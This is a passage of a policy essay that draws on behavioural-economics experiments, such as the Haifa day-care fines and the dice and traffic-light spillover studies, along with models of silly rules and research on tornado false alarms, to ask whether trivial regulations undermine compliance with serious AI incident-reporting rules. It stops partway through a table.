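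| Task after seeing the earlier player | Broke the rule after a true report | Broke the rule after a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 64% | 84% |
| Dots | 52% | 72% |
| Traffic lights | 55% | 61% |
| Traffic lights, after a turn at the dice | 61% | 79% |
| Traffic lights, after confirming a correct dice number | 71% | 71% |

Bad examples affected behavior under the similar rule almost as much as behavior in the dice task. The six-point rise at the traffic lights was not statistically significant. Each version had only a little over 90 people, so some of the difference between the similar and dissimilar rules could be due to chance.

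To explain the pattern, Goerg and colleagues assumed that people weigh money against doing what others consider right:

*U*(*x*) = *β* × *π*(*x*) + *φ* × *N*(*x*)

Here *π*(*x*) is what action *x* pays, and *N*(*x*) is how appropriate other students judged it, from 1 to 4. The ratio *φ*/*β* is how much money a person would give up to act one step more appropriately. Among people who had seen a false report, this ratio was 46% lower in the dice task, 13% lower in the dots task and 3% lower at the traffic lights. The first two drops fall just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.09). These results suggest that people who see a rule broken still know what is right but care less about it, mainly for rules of the same kind.

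The last two rows of the table come from a further experiment with 162 people. After watching the earlier player, some of them took their own turn at the dice before reaching the traffic lights. In this group, 67% of those who had seen a false report lied about the dice themselves, compared with 40% of those who had not, and they were then more likely to run the lights. For the other participants, the computer filled in the correct dice number and they could only confirm it. Among them, seeing a false report made no difference at the lights. So seeing someone break one rule led people to break a dissimilar rule only when they had first had the chance to break the original rule themselves.

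Goerg and colleagues also hired 99 people to enter library books into a database, without telling them it was an experiment. Some spent the first 25 minutes entering details from articles or biographies that described tax evasion by celebrities. Everyone then worked alone for two and a half hours beside a box of 20 pens. Among those who had read newspaper articles about tax evasion, 32% took at least one pen, compared with 4% of those who had only entered books. Among those who had read biographies, 25% took at least one pen when the text mentioned tax evasion, and nobody did when it was left out.

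The articles about tax evasion had no significant effect on how many books people entered. This fits the laboratory results, because people in a separate survey had rated tax evasion as more like stealing at work than like slacking. However, stories about rich people cheating on their taxes may also make readers feel that society is unfair, and that feeling could have contributed to the theft along with imitation.

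Roy (2021), in *Theory of Social Proof and Legal Compliance*, suggests that people also copy one another because they often don't know what the law requires. In one German study, only a third of people had heard of a major law on workplace harassment two years after it passed. Roy argues that people fill such gaps by watching how others behave, and that their experience with existing laws shapes what they expect of new ones. In a country where people widely ignore the law, a new law with weak enforcement may only add to the impression that compliance is optional. Roy doesn't test this theory that disobedience spreads from one law to another, but it could plausibly apply to companies, since few engineers will read a new AI statute and many will ask how their team handled the last one.

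### When two duties are close enough

If these findings carry over, disregard for a trivial duty should spread more readily to a serious one when the two share a regulator, a form and a compliance office. An engineer who despises the people behind the trivial duty would then despise those behind the serious one, since they are the same people. If her company adds its new incident report as the last page of the old risk form and sends both to the office that never replied, she would have good reason to expect no reply again, and colleagues who skip the form would also skip the incident report.

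None of these experiments varied the regulator, the form or the office, so this is an inference. The laboratory study suggests that a common authority isn't enough for disrespect to spread from one rule to another. The same experimenters set the dice, dots and traffic-light tasks, yet the bad example had little effect on the traffic-light task unless people had done the dice task first. Whether disrespect spreads may depend more on what the two rules require than on who imposes them.

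That would make some serious AI rules more vulnerable than others. Staff have to give an honest account of what a model might do or has done when they fill in a risk form or an incident report. Following a rule that two people must approve every transfer of a model's weights is quite a different task. Careless form-filling is therefore more likely to weaken incident reporting than the protection of weights, even if separate agencies handle the risk forms and the incident reports. Weaker incident reporting is a serious problem because regulators rely on it to learn about dangers inside companies.

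The dice experiments also imply that a trivial rule does more damage when people get used to breaking it. The engineer left half the boxes empty and nothing happened, which resembles the version in which participants could lie about the dice. A colleague who grumbled but completed every box would be less likely to go on to break other rules, as would staff whose software fills in the form correctly for them.

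### From unjust laws to useless forms

Most of the evidence for the first route concerns injustice, and few people have moral convictions about paperwork. If spillover requires a violated moral conviction, as the pen experiment suggests, a merely useless form shouldn't cause it. Nadler suggests that laws people consider "downright foolish" might have the same effect as unjust ones, but she didn't test any. The results apply better to engineers who think an AI rule is morally wrong, perhaps because they believe it protects a politically favored company or delays a medicine.

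Imitation is the more likely way for a useless rule to weaken compliance with other rules, because people can copy a violation whatever the reason for it. An engineer may skip a form because it is pointless, because she is busy or because she dislikes the government, but her colleagues will see the same blank form in each case. The rule's uselessness would then matter mainly because it leads the first few people to openly stop complying.

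The size of the effect depends on how many people stop obeying a rule when it seems pointless. In the traffic-light experiment by Gächter and colleagues, about seven percentage points fewer people obeyed when waiting helped nobody. If that drop spread to other rules in the same proportions as dishonesty did in the dice study, compliance would fall by six or seven points for a similar duty and by about two for a dissimilar one. This estimate is rough because the dice study measured reactions to a bad example, not to a pointless rule.

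The acts in these studies were also minor. People kept pens, lied for a few dollars or guessed how likely they were to park illegally. Closing a log that may record a deceptive model is much more serious, and the engineer is professionally responsible for it. The library workers were closest to her situation because they had a real job to do. Their reading made some of them steal, but it didn't make them work less. Incident reporting depends on honesty as well as effort, so the result is only partly reassuring.

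Almost nothing is known about how long these effects last. Nadler's students spent less than 35 minutes on the news stories before she measured their intentions, and she writes that how stable the effect is remains an open question. Mullen and Nadler collected their participants' pens at the end of a single session. The library study had the longest interval, with researchers counting the pens after two and a half hours, but some workers may have pocketed theirs in the first few minutes. None of these experiments can show that a year of useless forms would affect how an engineer treats a later law, though some fines have had effects that continued after the fines ended.

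A year of filling in forms is much more exposure than reading six newspaper stories, so the effect might be stronger. It could also fade once the forms stop. Nadler measured students' intentions while the unjust laws were fresh in their minds, because people act on their attitudes more when they can easily recall them. An engineer who still fills in the useless form before every training run is regularly reminded of her contempt for it. By that reasoning, a trivial form that is still in use when the reporting law takes effect is a greater danger than one the company dropped a year earlier.

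## Can a badly designed rule replace the wish to act safely?

The engineer might report the suspicious log even if no law required it, because she doesn't want a deceptive model to hurt anyone. Economists use the term "motivational crowding" to describe how an outside incentive or control, such as a rule, can weaken people's own motivation ("crowding out") or strengthen it ("crowding in"). If a trivial rule crowded out the engineer's concern, she might care less about preventing harm when a serious rule arrived, whatever she thought of the regulator.

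### Why a small penalty can do worse than none

A simple formula captures the idea:

*E*(*f*) = *a* × *f* + *M*(*f*)

Here *E* is a person's effort, *f* is the penalty she expects for not making that effort, and *a* is the effort each unit of penalty adds. *M*(*f*) is her own motivation, which the penalty may lower or raise. Conventional economic models leave out the penalty's effect on motivation, so in them a penalty can only increase effort.

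Suppose the engineer spends ten hours a month reviewing logs because she cares what is in them. Her company then introduces a penalty for neglecting them. Each $100 of expected penalty adds an hour of work a month, but having any penalty at all cuts the time she would spend out of her own motivation from ten hours to four.

| Expected penalty | Hours due to the penalty | Hours due to her own motivation | Total |
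|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| $300 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| $600 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Any penalty below $600 makes the engineer do less than she did voluntarily. A colleague who never looked at a log on his own has no motivation to lose, so the $300 penalty would get three hours out of him. If the penalty persuaded the engineer that the logs matter and raised the time she would spend voluntarily to 12 hours, $300 would bring her total to 15.

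Regulatory theater often carries small penalties or none, so crowding out can outweigh deterrence. But in the same example, a trivial rule need not weaken a later serious one. If the serious rule carries a $1,000 penalty, the engineer works 14 hours whether or not a trivial rule came first, because the serious penalty alone would cut the hours she works from motivation to four. The trivial rule does extra damage only if the serious rule alone would have left her motivation intact. In that case, she would have worked 20 hours without the trivial rule, but she works 14 after it because her motivation never recovered.

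In a 2012 survey of 50 experiments, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes found that crowding out was common and crowding in was less common.

### Paying to be late

The most famous example is a fine for parents who picked up their children late from day care. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. When a parent was late, a teacher had to stay past the four o'clock closing time. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. A babysitter at the time cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

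| Average late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high for the four weeks after it ended. One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents had regarded the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. On this account, they still saw it as a service when the price fell to zero.

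The other explanation is about what parents feared, not their conscience. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something worse than a fine, such as the center refusing to keep their child. The fine suggested to them that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect, and they still remembered this after it ended. Lateness also rose over several weeks, as it would if parents were cautiously testing how the centers would respond. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation.

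If early token fines weaken companies' sense of duty, the loss may persist after a serious rule takes effect. But if companies have only learned from the fines that regulators are lenient, a much larger penalty should quickly correct that impression.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up by the same researchers, tracked individual families at ten centers. Lateness again rose after the fine was introduced, and this time it rose significantly further once the fine ended. The families who were initially late most often increased their lateness the most. This is slightly awkward for the moral explanation, since one might expect the most punctual parents to have the most sense of duty to lose. But punctual parents may also have had less use for the extra time.

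Attempts to reproduce the result elsewhere have produced different results. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues gave online workers scenarios modeled on the Haifa centers. The fine reduced how late participants expected to be, and their moral view of lateness didn't shift as the price explanation predicts. Participants were only predicting their behavior, so these findings deserve less weight than the Haifa pickup records.

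Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, got the opposite result with real parents when it began fining late pickups at its 32 after-school centers in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, according to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014). Parents had helped design the scheme through a working group. The town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff and said little about the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases.

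The town did all of this at once, so nobody can tell which feature mattered, and comparing one year with the next can't rule out other causes. Still, these parents had plenty of motivation to lose, since only about 0.6% of pickups were late before the fine, compared with roughly 5% in Haifa. They also faced the threat of exclusion, so they had no reason to think the fine was the worst that could happen.

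### Distrust and autonomy

Control can also offend people. In a 2006 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one participant decided how much to give up for the benefit of another, who could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. Most participants gave less when the other person imposed a minimum, even though ruling out the smallest amounts should raise the average if motivation stays the same. Many of them said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

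FORRT's replication database entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, with mixed results. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues largely confirmed in 2012 that control has hidden costs, but the costs were usually too small to cancel out its benefits. The insult may also depend on who imposes the control. A manager who introduces a form for one team after a mistake plainly doubts that team, but a law that covers every frontier developer isn't aimed at any one of them.

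Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory offers a third explanation. People work more willingly when they feel that their actions are their own, and pressure or payment can weaken that feeling. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper and colleagues promised a certificate for drawing to some nursery-school children who already liked to draw. One to two weeks later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no promise. Children who got the certificate as a surprise showed no such drop, so the drop seems to have come from drawing in exchange for a reward rather than from the reward itself.

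Giving engineers more choices won't necessarily be enough to protect their motivation. *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* (Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi, 2017) notes that research has linked choice to both higher and lower motivation, perhaps depending on how much control it gives people and how much effort it takes. Letting the engineer choose between three versions of a useless form would give her more work and very little control.

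### Rules with weak enforcement

In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) tested a poorly enforced government rule in rural Colombia, a case closer to regulated industry than parents and preschoolers. They divided 112 villagers into groups of eight. In each round, every villager chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend gathering firewood. Gathering paid the individual but damaged the whole group's water supply through soil erosion. A group earned most if everyone gathered for one month, but purely selfish players would have gathered for six. Without any rule, villagers already showed some restraint, averaging a little over four months.

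Five of the groups then received a quota of one month. Each villager had a one-in-16 chance of an audit in each round, with a penalty of 100 points for every month above the quota. The expected penalty for an extra month was therefore only 6.25 points, too little to make a selfish person obey. Villagers still gathered for less than two months on average in the first round. They averaged 2.6 months over the first three rounds but were back up to 4.1 over the last three, statistically indistinguishable from the level before the quota.

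The case for crowding out rests on a comparison with what a selfish person would have done. Even a weak penalty gives such a person a reason to gather somewhat less. The villagers ended up gathering about as much as before, so Cardenas and colleagues infer that the villagers' own restraint had shrunk. Before the quota, the villagers gathered for 3.5 months less than would have earned each of them the most. By the end, the gap was 1.7 months. In four of the five groups it had almost vanished, but in the fifth it had grown sharply, which is a good reason for caution.

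The experiment in rural Colombia shows fairly clearly that the benefit of a weak rule can wear off, but less clearly that the rule does harm. EconPort's teaching summary, *A Crowding out Experiment in Rural Colombia*, goes too far in concluding that the weak quota left villagers worse off than no quota. Over the whole period with the quota, villagers earned more than before, 449 points a round compared with 377, because so many obeyed at first. Average earnings after penalties did fall from 403 points a round just before the quota to 366 in the final rounds. However, the expected penalty at the final level of gathering was about 20 points a round, which could account for half of that fall.

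The other nine groups had no quota, but they could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their average fell from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed lower. Conversation had a smaller effect than the quota at first, but the effect lasted longer.

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports two laboratory studies in which people cooperated less under weak sanctions than under none. The participants played managers whose industry had agreed to cut its pollution. The second study suggested that a sanction led them to treat keeping the agreement as a business decision rather than an ethical one. A manager who thinks this way compares the expected fine with the cost of running the pollution-control equipment, and a weak fine is lower than that cost.

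A law that attached a token fine to an AI company's existing safety promise could have a similar effect. But these managers were playing a role for an hour or so, with no customers, colleagues or reputation to consider. Real executives may well treat safety as a business decision even without a fine.

### When people believe a mandate works

The studies so far offer little evidence about pointless rules, since the Haifa parents and the Colombian villagers could see what their rules were for. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) offers better evidence. It reports an April 2022 survey of 3,306 Germans about five climate measures and five Covid measures. Respondents rated how much they agreed with following each measure themselves, first if the government strongly recommended it and then if the government enforced it.

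Enforcement reduced agreement with the measures in many cases. For example, 63% agreed with limiting their living room to 21°C if this was voluntary, but only 25% if it was compulsory. The average loss of agreement was 52% larger for the climate measures than for the Covid ones. People who described themselves as more altruistic agreed more with voluntary measures but also reacted more negatively to enforcement, as one would expect if enforcement can only crowd out goodwill that people already have.

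For most of the measures, people who thought a measure worked objected much less to its enforcement. Among those convinced that masks and travel limits worked, enforcement increased agreement. Schmelz and Bowles connect this to Lepper's view that "superfluous constraints" are especially damaging to motivation. On that view, a pointless rule should crowd out more motivation than an equally strict but useful one. This is the closest this research comes to supporting the claim about regulatory theater.

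The link may not be causal. The researchers point out that a driver who hates the idea of a car ban may find it comfortable to believe that car bans don't work. Belief in effectiveness also failed to soften opposition to limits on meat and home heating, which people may experience as intrusions into their private lives. Describing enforcement to some respondents as a way to stop free riders, or as an expression of shared values, made virtually no difference. This suggests that a better explanation may not make an unpopular rule more acceptable.

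The survey also measured willingness, not compliance. The researchers didn't ask people whether they would obey, because they expected most Germans to say yes. Agreement does seem to predict behavior when people are free to choose. In earlier rounds of the survey, agreement with voluntary Covid measures accurately predicted how many people later got vaccinated or used the contact-tracing app. Dislike of Covid mandates also held steady over two years, so people didn't get used to them.

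Schmelz and Bowles suspect that resentment can spread from one policy to others. They suggest that anger over mask and vaccine mandates turned into hostility toward health professionals, governments and scientists. Their survey didn't test this, and Cardenas and colleagues also raise such spillover only as a possibility.

None of this led the researchers to oppose mandates. "Mandates can sometimes get you over a hump and tipping point," Bowles told Mother Jones (2026), while warning that they have costs. Their model of electric cars shows how. A person buys an electric car if

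*c*ₑ − *v* < *c*꜀

where *c*ₑ is the cost of an electric car, *c*꜀ is the cost of a conventional one, and *v* is the extra amount the buyer would pay to help the climate. A ban on conventional cars in city centers may lower *v* by annoying people, but it also raises *c*꜀. As more people buy electric cars, *c*ₑ falls, because manufacturers produce them more cheaply and charging stations spread. A temporary ban can therefore start a change that continues after the ban ends, unless it reduces *v* so much that sales never reach the tipping point.

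A small charge can even strengthen motivation, so a penalty's effect doesn't depend only on its size. Ireland's 2002 tax on plastic bags was modest, but it almost eliminated their use, apparently because it reminded shoppers of environmental values they already held.

### Crowding out without contempt

Crowding out is easy to confuse with a loss of perceived legitimacy, but either can happen without the other. A parent in Haifa could consider the fine fair, respect the manager who introduced it and still start coming late because the fine made lateness feel acceptable. So even a sensible rule can crowd out motivation. An engineer who has never cared about safety has no safety motivation to lose, but she can still lose respect for a regulator that wastes her time.

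The two problems need different remedies. Listening to engineers and dropping useless questions may restore their respect for a rule, but it won't help much if a fine has led the company to see breaking the rule as something it can buy. The penalty then has to look less like a fee. It could grow with each repeat violation, or require the company to fix the problem as well as pay. Removing the fine may not be enough, since parents at the Haifa daycares kept coming late after their fine was removed.

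A pointless rule could make an engineer lose both respect for the regulator and her own motivation to work safely, and counting violations wouldn't separate the two effects. Looking at safety work that no rule covers could separate them, because she should do less of it if she has lost her own motivation but not if she has only lost respect for the regulator.

### What AI developers have to lose

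At an AI company, this kind of motivation is most likely to matter in work that costs the firm little and that outsiders can't easily see. For example, an engineer might look into a strange result because it bothers her, a tester might try one more attack after finishing the required list, or somebody might warn another team about a fault over lunch. A form that seems to list everything an employee has to do could discourage all of this. A company could check by counting voluntary reports of odd model behavior before and after it introduces a form, ideally starting with a few randomly chosen teams.

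Competition probably leaves companies with less voluntary restraint for a rule to crowd out when they choose a model's release date. A company that would release as soon as the law allowed, because it would lose customers by waiting a month, has no such restraint. Even a weak penalty can then only help, like the $300 penalty for the colleague who never read a log.

Some companies may be willing to wait only if their rivals do too. An enforced rule could make them more willing to hold back by removing the fear that a less careful competitor will take advantage. Schmelz and Bowles expected many Germans to welcome enforcement for this reason and found that most did not, but their respondents were thinking about their own homes and diets. A company losing business to a careless rival has a more obvious reason to want everyone bound by the same rule.

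Fines may also affect executives and engineers differently. The company pays the penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and executives of a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars could see it as the price of keeping quiet. An engineer doesn't pay the fine, and if she loses motivation, it is more likely because someone else now seems to be responsible. Cardenas and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that outside control can shift responsibility to the regulator and relieve individuals of their sense of obligation. An engineer whose company has a risk office, a form and a legal deadline may assume that catching a deceptive model is the risk office's job.

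A serious rule can make up for some lost motivation with strong penalties, but only where somebody can detect a violation. An inspector can check whether a company filed a report within fifteen days of discovering an incident, but would find it much harder to prove that an engineer glanced at a log, felt uneasy and decided not to look further.

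## How pointless rules can strengthen or weaken belief in the regulator

The best argument that trivial rules can help serious ones is that they give people more chances to see whether the state enforces its rules. An engineer deciding whether to report a deceptive model may want to know whether the state punishes companies that keep quiet. Serious incidents are rare, so she has hardly any cases to learn from, but late paperwork is common. If the state reliably fines companies for late paperwork, she can learn that it enforces its rules without any company having to hide a dangerous model first.

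### Silly rules in a simulated group

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) turned this idea into a mathematical model. It calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and "important" if it does. A dress code is silly by this definition, and a speed limit is important. People can still care deeply about silly rules. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The villagers mock one man for making his arrows too long and decorating them with bright feathers.

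In the model, the 100 members of a group meet in random pairs. At each meeting, one member is the victim and the other the bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members always punish violations and others never do. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains one point when the outsider obeys and loses one when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points, but still sees whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers give up a little of their score at every meeting to show that they are willing to punish.

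Members don't know what share of the group, *θ*, are punishers. On average, a meeting about an important rule is worth this much to the victim:

*θ* × 1 + (1 − *θ*) × (−1) = 2*θ* − 1

Leaving aside the cost of punishing, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. A member who doubts this can leave permanently and receive nothing afterwards. Each meeting provides one more observation of *θ*, and meetings about silly rules are in addition to the important ones. If 90% of meetings concern silly rules, a member gets ten observations for every important meeting instead of one, without any extra danger.

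Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings they tried.

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Members' initial belief | Groups with many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, with confidence | Collapsed more often than others as costs rose |
| False alarm about enforcement | 60% | 60%, with great uncertainty | Survived better, if the rules were cheap |
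| Real failure of enforcement | 40% | 60%, with great uncertainty | Broke up faster, if the rules were cheap |

In the stable group, members behave as if they have already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so meeting one more non-punisher lowers their estimate of the share of punishers only from 60% to 59%. After the false alarm, they behave as if they have seen only two people, and a single non-punisher lowers the estimate to 40%. They may then abandon a group worth staying in. Silly rules soon give them enough observations to correct the estimate. When 90% of meetings concerned silly rules that demanded little of members, about 75% of groups still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing.

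When enforcement had really failed, members were right to leave, and those in groups with many silly rules discovered the failure sooner. Most of these groups had collapsed within a few time steps.

Silly rules can do more harm than good if punishers lose too many points by showing that they are willing to punish. With 60% punishers, an important meeting is worth 0.2 points to the victim, or 0.1 points on average to a member who is the victim half the time. If a punisher loses 0.02 points per meeting by showing her willingness to punish, she still gains overall when every meeting is important. If 19 silly meetings accompany each important one, she loses 0.4 points to gain 0.1. At 0.02 points per meeting, groups with the most silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their members throughout.

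In the model, punishers enforce every rule equally, so their response to a silly violation perfectly predicts their response to an important one. A real regulator might fine companies for missing forms, which are easy to spot, but lack the expertise to uncover a hidden incident. Members of the simulated group also know which rules are silly and never think less of anyone because of them. The model therefore can't show whether contempt for a rule-maker would outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

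### Practice at enforcement

Silly rules may also make enforcers more skillful. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied this with eight simulated foragers that learned everything by trial and error. The foragers normally earned four points for each berry they ate, and the berries came in 24 colors. One color was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, a forager began to earn only one point per berry. Because of the delay, the foragers never learned to avoid the poisonous berry on their own.

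The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. Any forager that ate one changed color, which only the other foragers could see. Another forager could then punish the offender, who lost 35 points while the punisher gained 15. In a further version, the researchers also made one harmless berry taboo.

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of taboos. Foragers with both taboos spent less time poisoned than those with only the useful one. They broke more taboos early in training, which gave them more practice at punishing violations. Catching an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, so practice on the harmless berry also improved enforcement of the useful taboo. Reliable punishment then made it easier to learn which berries to avoid. Populations that punished more often early on spent less time poisoned later, although this correlation was not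 quite statistically significant for populations with both taboos.

The extra taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle stages of training. Each successful punishment lowered that score by 20 points, and avoiding a harmless berry did nothing to raise it. The researchers think such losses weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, tested when the extra taboo helped most. The taboo tended to help more when the danger was harder to identify, because there were more colors of berry or the poison took longer to act, though the pattern was uneven. This is relevant to AI, where a dangerous practice might cause harm only years later. A new AI regulator's staff could also use minor cases to learn how to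 demand documents, handle appeals and collect fines before they face a company that has hidden a serious incident.

Neither study tests human firms. The simulated agents only maximize points, and the foragers cannot resent a taboo on a harmless berry. People do seem to generalize from one rule to another when they watch enforcement. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to various breaches of social norms, such as swearing at a daycare center. Participants then saw how other people had reacted to a different set of breaches, where 68% of the reactions were one kind of punishment. When they answered the original questions again, they chose that punishment more often. But they were imagining themselves as enforcers, and nearly all were women who had responded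 to a Facebook advertisement, so the result is weak evidence of how companies respond to a regulator.

Observers may also fail to learn from others' punishments. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed AI language models in simulated communities with hidden, arbitrary rules. The models sometimes changed their behavior after being sanctioned themselves, but struggled to work out a rule from seeing others sanctioned. Company lawyers are probably better at this, but they still have to hear about the cases. If a regulator settles each minor violation by private letter, only the company that receives the letter learns from it.

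### Two lessons from one rule

People can learn two things from how a regulator handles a pointless rule: whether it enforces its rules and whether it knows what is dangerous. The simulations deal only with enforcement. Two simple calculations, using only illustrative numbers, show how the two lessons can conflict.

Suppose a company has no idea how often the state punishes violations. Statisticians could represent its belief as a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is equivalent to having already seen two violations punished and two ignored. If the company then sees the state punish *k* out of *n* violations, the enforcement rate it expects is:

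(2 + *k*) / (4 + *n*)

The company's estimate starts at 0.50. If it watches eight rivals break a trivial filing rule and the state punishes seven of them, its estimate rises to 9/12, or 0.75. If the state punishes only one, the estimate falls to 3/12, or 0.25. The company may reasonably think these cases are weaker evidence about serious rules, since a missing form is easier to detect than a hidden incident. If it counts each trivial case as half an observation, its estimates become 0.69 and 0.31.

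Competence is a separate matter. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the regulator is competent, meaning that it can tell which practices are dangerous. She expects a competent regulator to issue a pointless rule with probability 0.2 and an incompetent one to do so with probability 0.6. After she sees one pointless rule, Bayes' theorem gives this probability that the regulator is competent:

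(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44

A second pointless rule lowers it to 0.21. Sensible rules can raise it again, but slowly. Under the same assumptions, the engineer would have to see three in a row for it to reach 0.67, which is still slightly below where she began.

The drop depends on how surprising a pointless rule is. If the engineer thinks even a competent regulator has a 0.4 probability of issuing one, perhaps because legislators force it to, a single pointless rule lowers her belief only to 0.61. The calculation also treats each rule as independent evidence, but two pointless rules from the same hurried amendment should count as little more than one.

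A regulator that strictly enforces a pointless rule can therefore convince companies both that it will punish them and that it doesn't understand the danger. The second belief matters most in borderline cases such as the engineer's ambiguous log.

### False tornado warnings

Research on tornado warnings partly tests how doubts about competence affect behavior. The American government doesn't fine people for ignoring a warning, so fear of punishment can't explain why people take shelter. About three-quarters of the country's tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the area and period covered. Forecasters have long worried about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms ignore a warning of a real tornado.

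Some evidence suggests that false tornado alarms make people less likely to take shelter after later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that prove false. It found that a ratio one standard deviation higher increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32% in tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. This evidence is indirect because the data recorded casualties but not whether people took shelter.

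For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a storm what they had done in response. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and their odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

However, the ratio did not predict how many false alarms people thought there were once the researchers controlled for other factors. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as one or two on a ten-point scale, even though most areas had a ratio above 50%. If people barely notice false alarms, the alarms probably did not make them distrust the forecasters. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter, and Trainor and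 colleagues urge caution about their result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Participants guessed that 39% of warnings were false, while the actual average for their counties was 87–88%. About 30% lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether participants had taken protective action. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

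People in these surveys were more likely to take action if they thought the forecasters were accurate. Each additional percentage point of perceived accuracy went with 1.4% to 1.7% higher odds of taking action, so someone who rated accuracy at 90% had at least twice the odds of someone who rated it at 40%. But perceived accuracy was almost unrelated to how common people thought false alarms were, so they don't seem to base their trust in forecasters on counting mistakes.

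Studies of tornado warnings also disagree about whether false alarms make people complacent. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues that supports each link in the cry-wolf theory. In that study, higher false-alarm ratios led people to perceive more false alarms, which reduced their trust in the National Weather Service and their willingness to respond to hypothetical warnings. But the 23 survivors of two deadly Georgia tornadoes whom Demuth and colleagues interviewed had followed the threat closely, and many had failed to shelter because they had nowhere safe to go. An AI company could similarly be wrong to blame cynicism for unreported incidents if its engineers had no time to write the reports.

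Repeated false alarms may delay people's response without stopping it. In Carnation, Washington, where sirens have repeatedly given false alarms, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. An engineer who distrusted her regulator might similarly look for more proof before reporting a suspicious log, and that delay would be harmful if the company had only fifteen days to report it.

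A false alarm also differs from a pointless rule because forecasters may have had a good reason to issue it. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, the most common answers described a justified warning, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. But 35% described an unjustified warning, and some accused forecasters of lying. Agencies can reduce such skepticism by being open, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023). A rule that never had a good reason would be harder to excuse than a justified warning.

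Tornadoes are also a familiar danger, and people who heed the warnings protect themselves. An engineer has never seen a catastrophe caused by a deceptive model, and a report from her would mostly protect strangers. She therefore has to rely more on the regulator's judgment, so evidence that the regulator is incompetent might influence her more than it would influence someone deciding whether to shelter from a tornado.

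### Which trivial rules help

Enforcement and competence both affect whether a company reports an incident. In a simple model, it reports if:

*p* × *F* + *q* × *H* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the state would punish the company for staying silent, *F* is the penalty, *q* is the chance that the regulator is competent enough to use the report to prevent harm, *H* is how much the company cares about that harm, and *k* is the cost of reporting. The left side adds up the company's reasons to report.

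Suppose *F* and *H* are each worth 100 points, and punishment is only a tenth as likely for an incident that inspectors would probably miss. The next table combines these numbers, which are also illustrative, with the beliefs from the two calculations above.

| Earlier experience | Reason to report an incident inspectors would notice | Reason to report one they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
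| No trivial rule | 120 | 75 |
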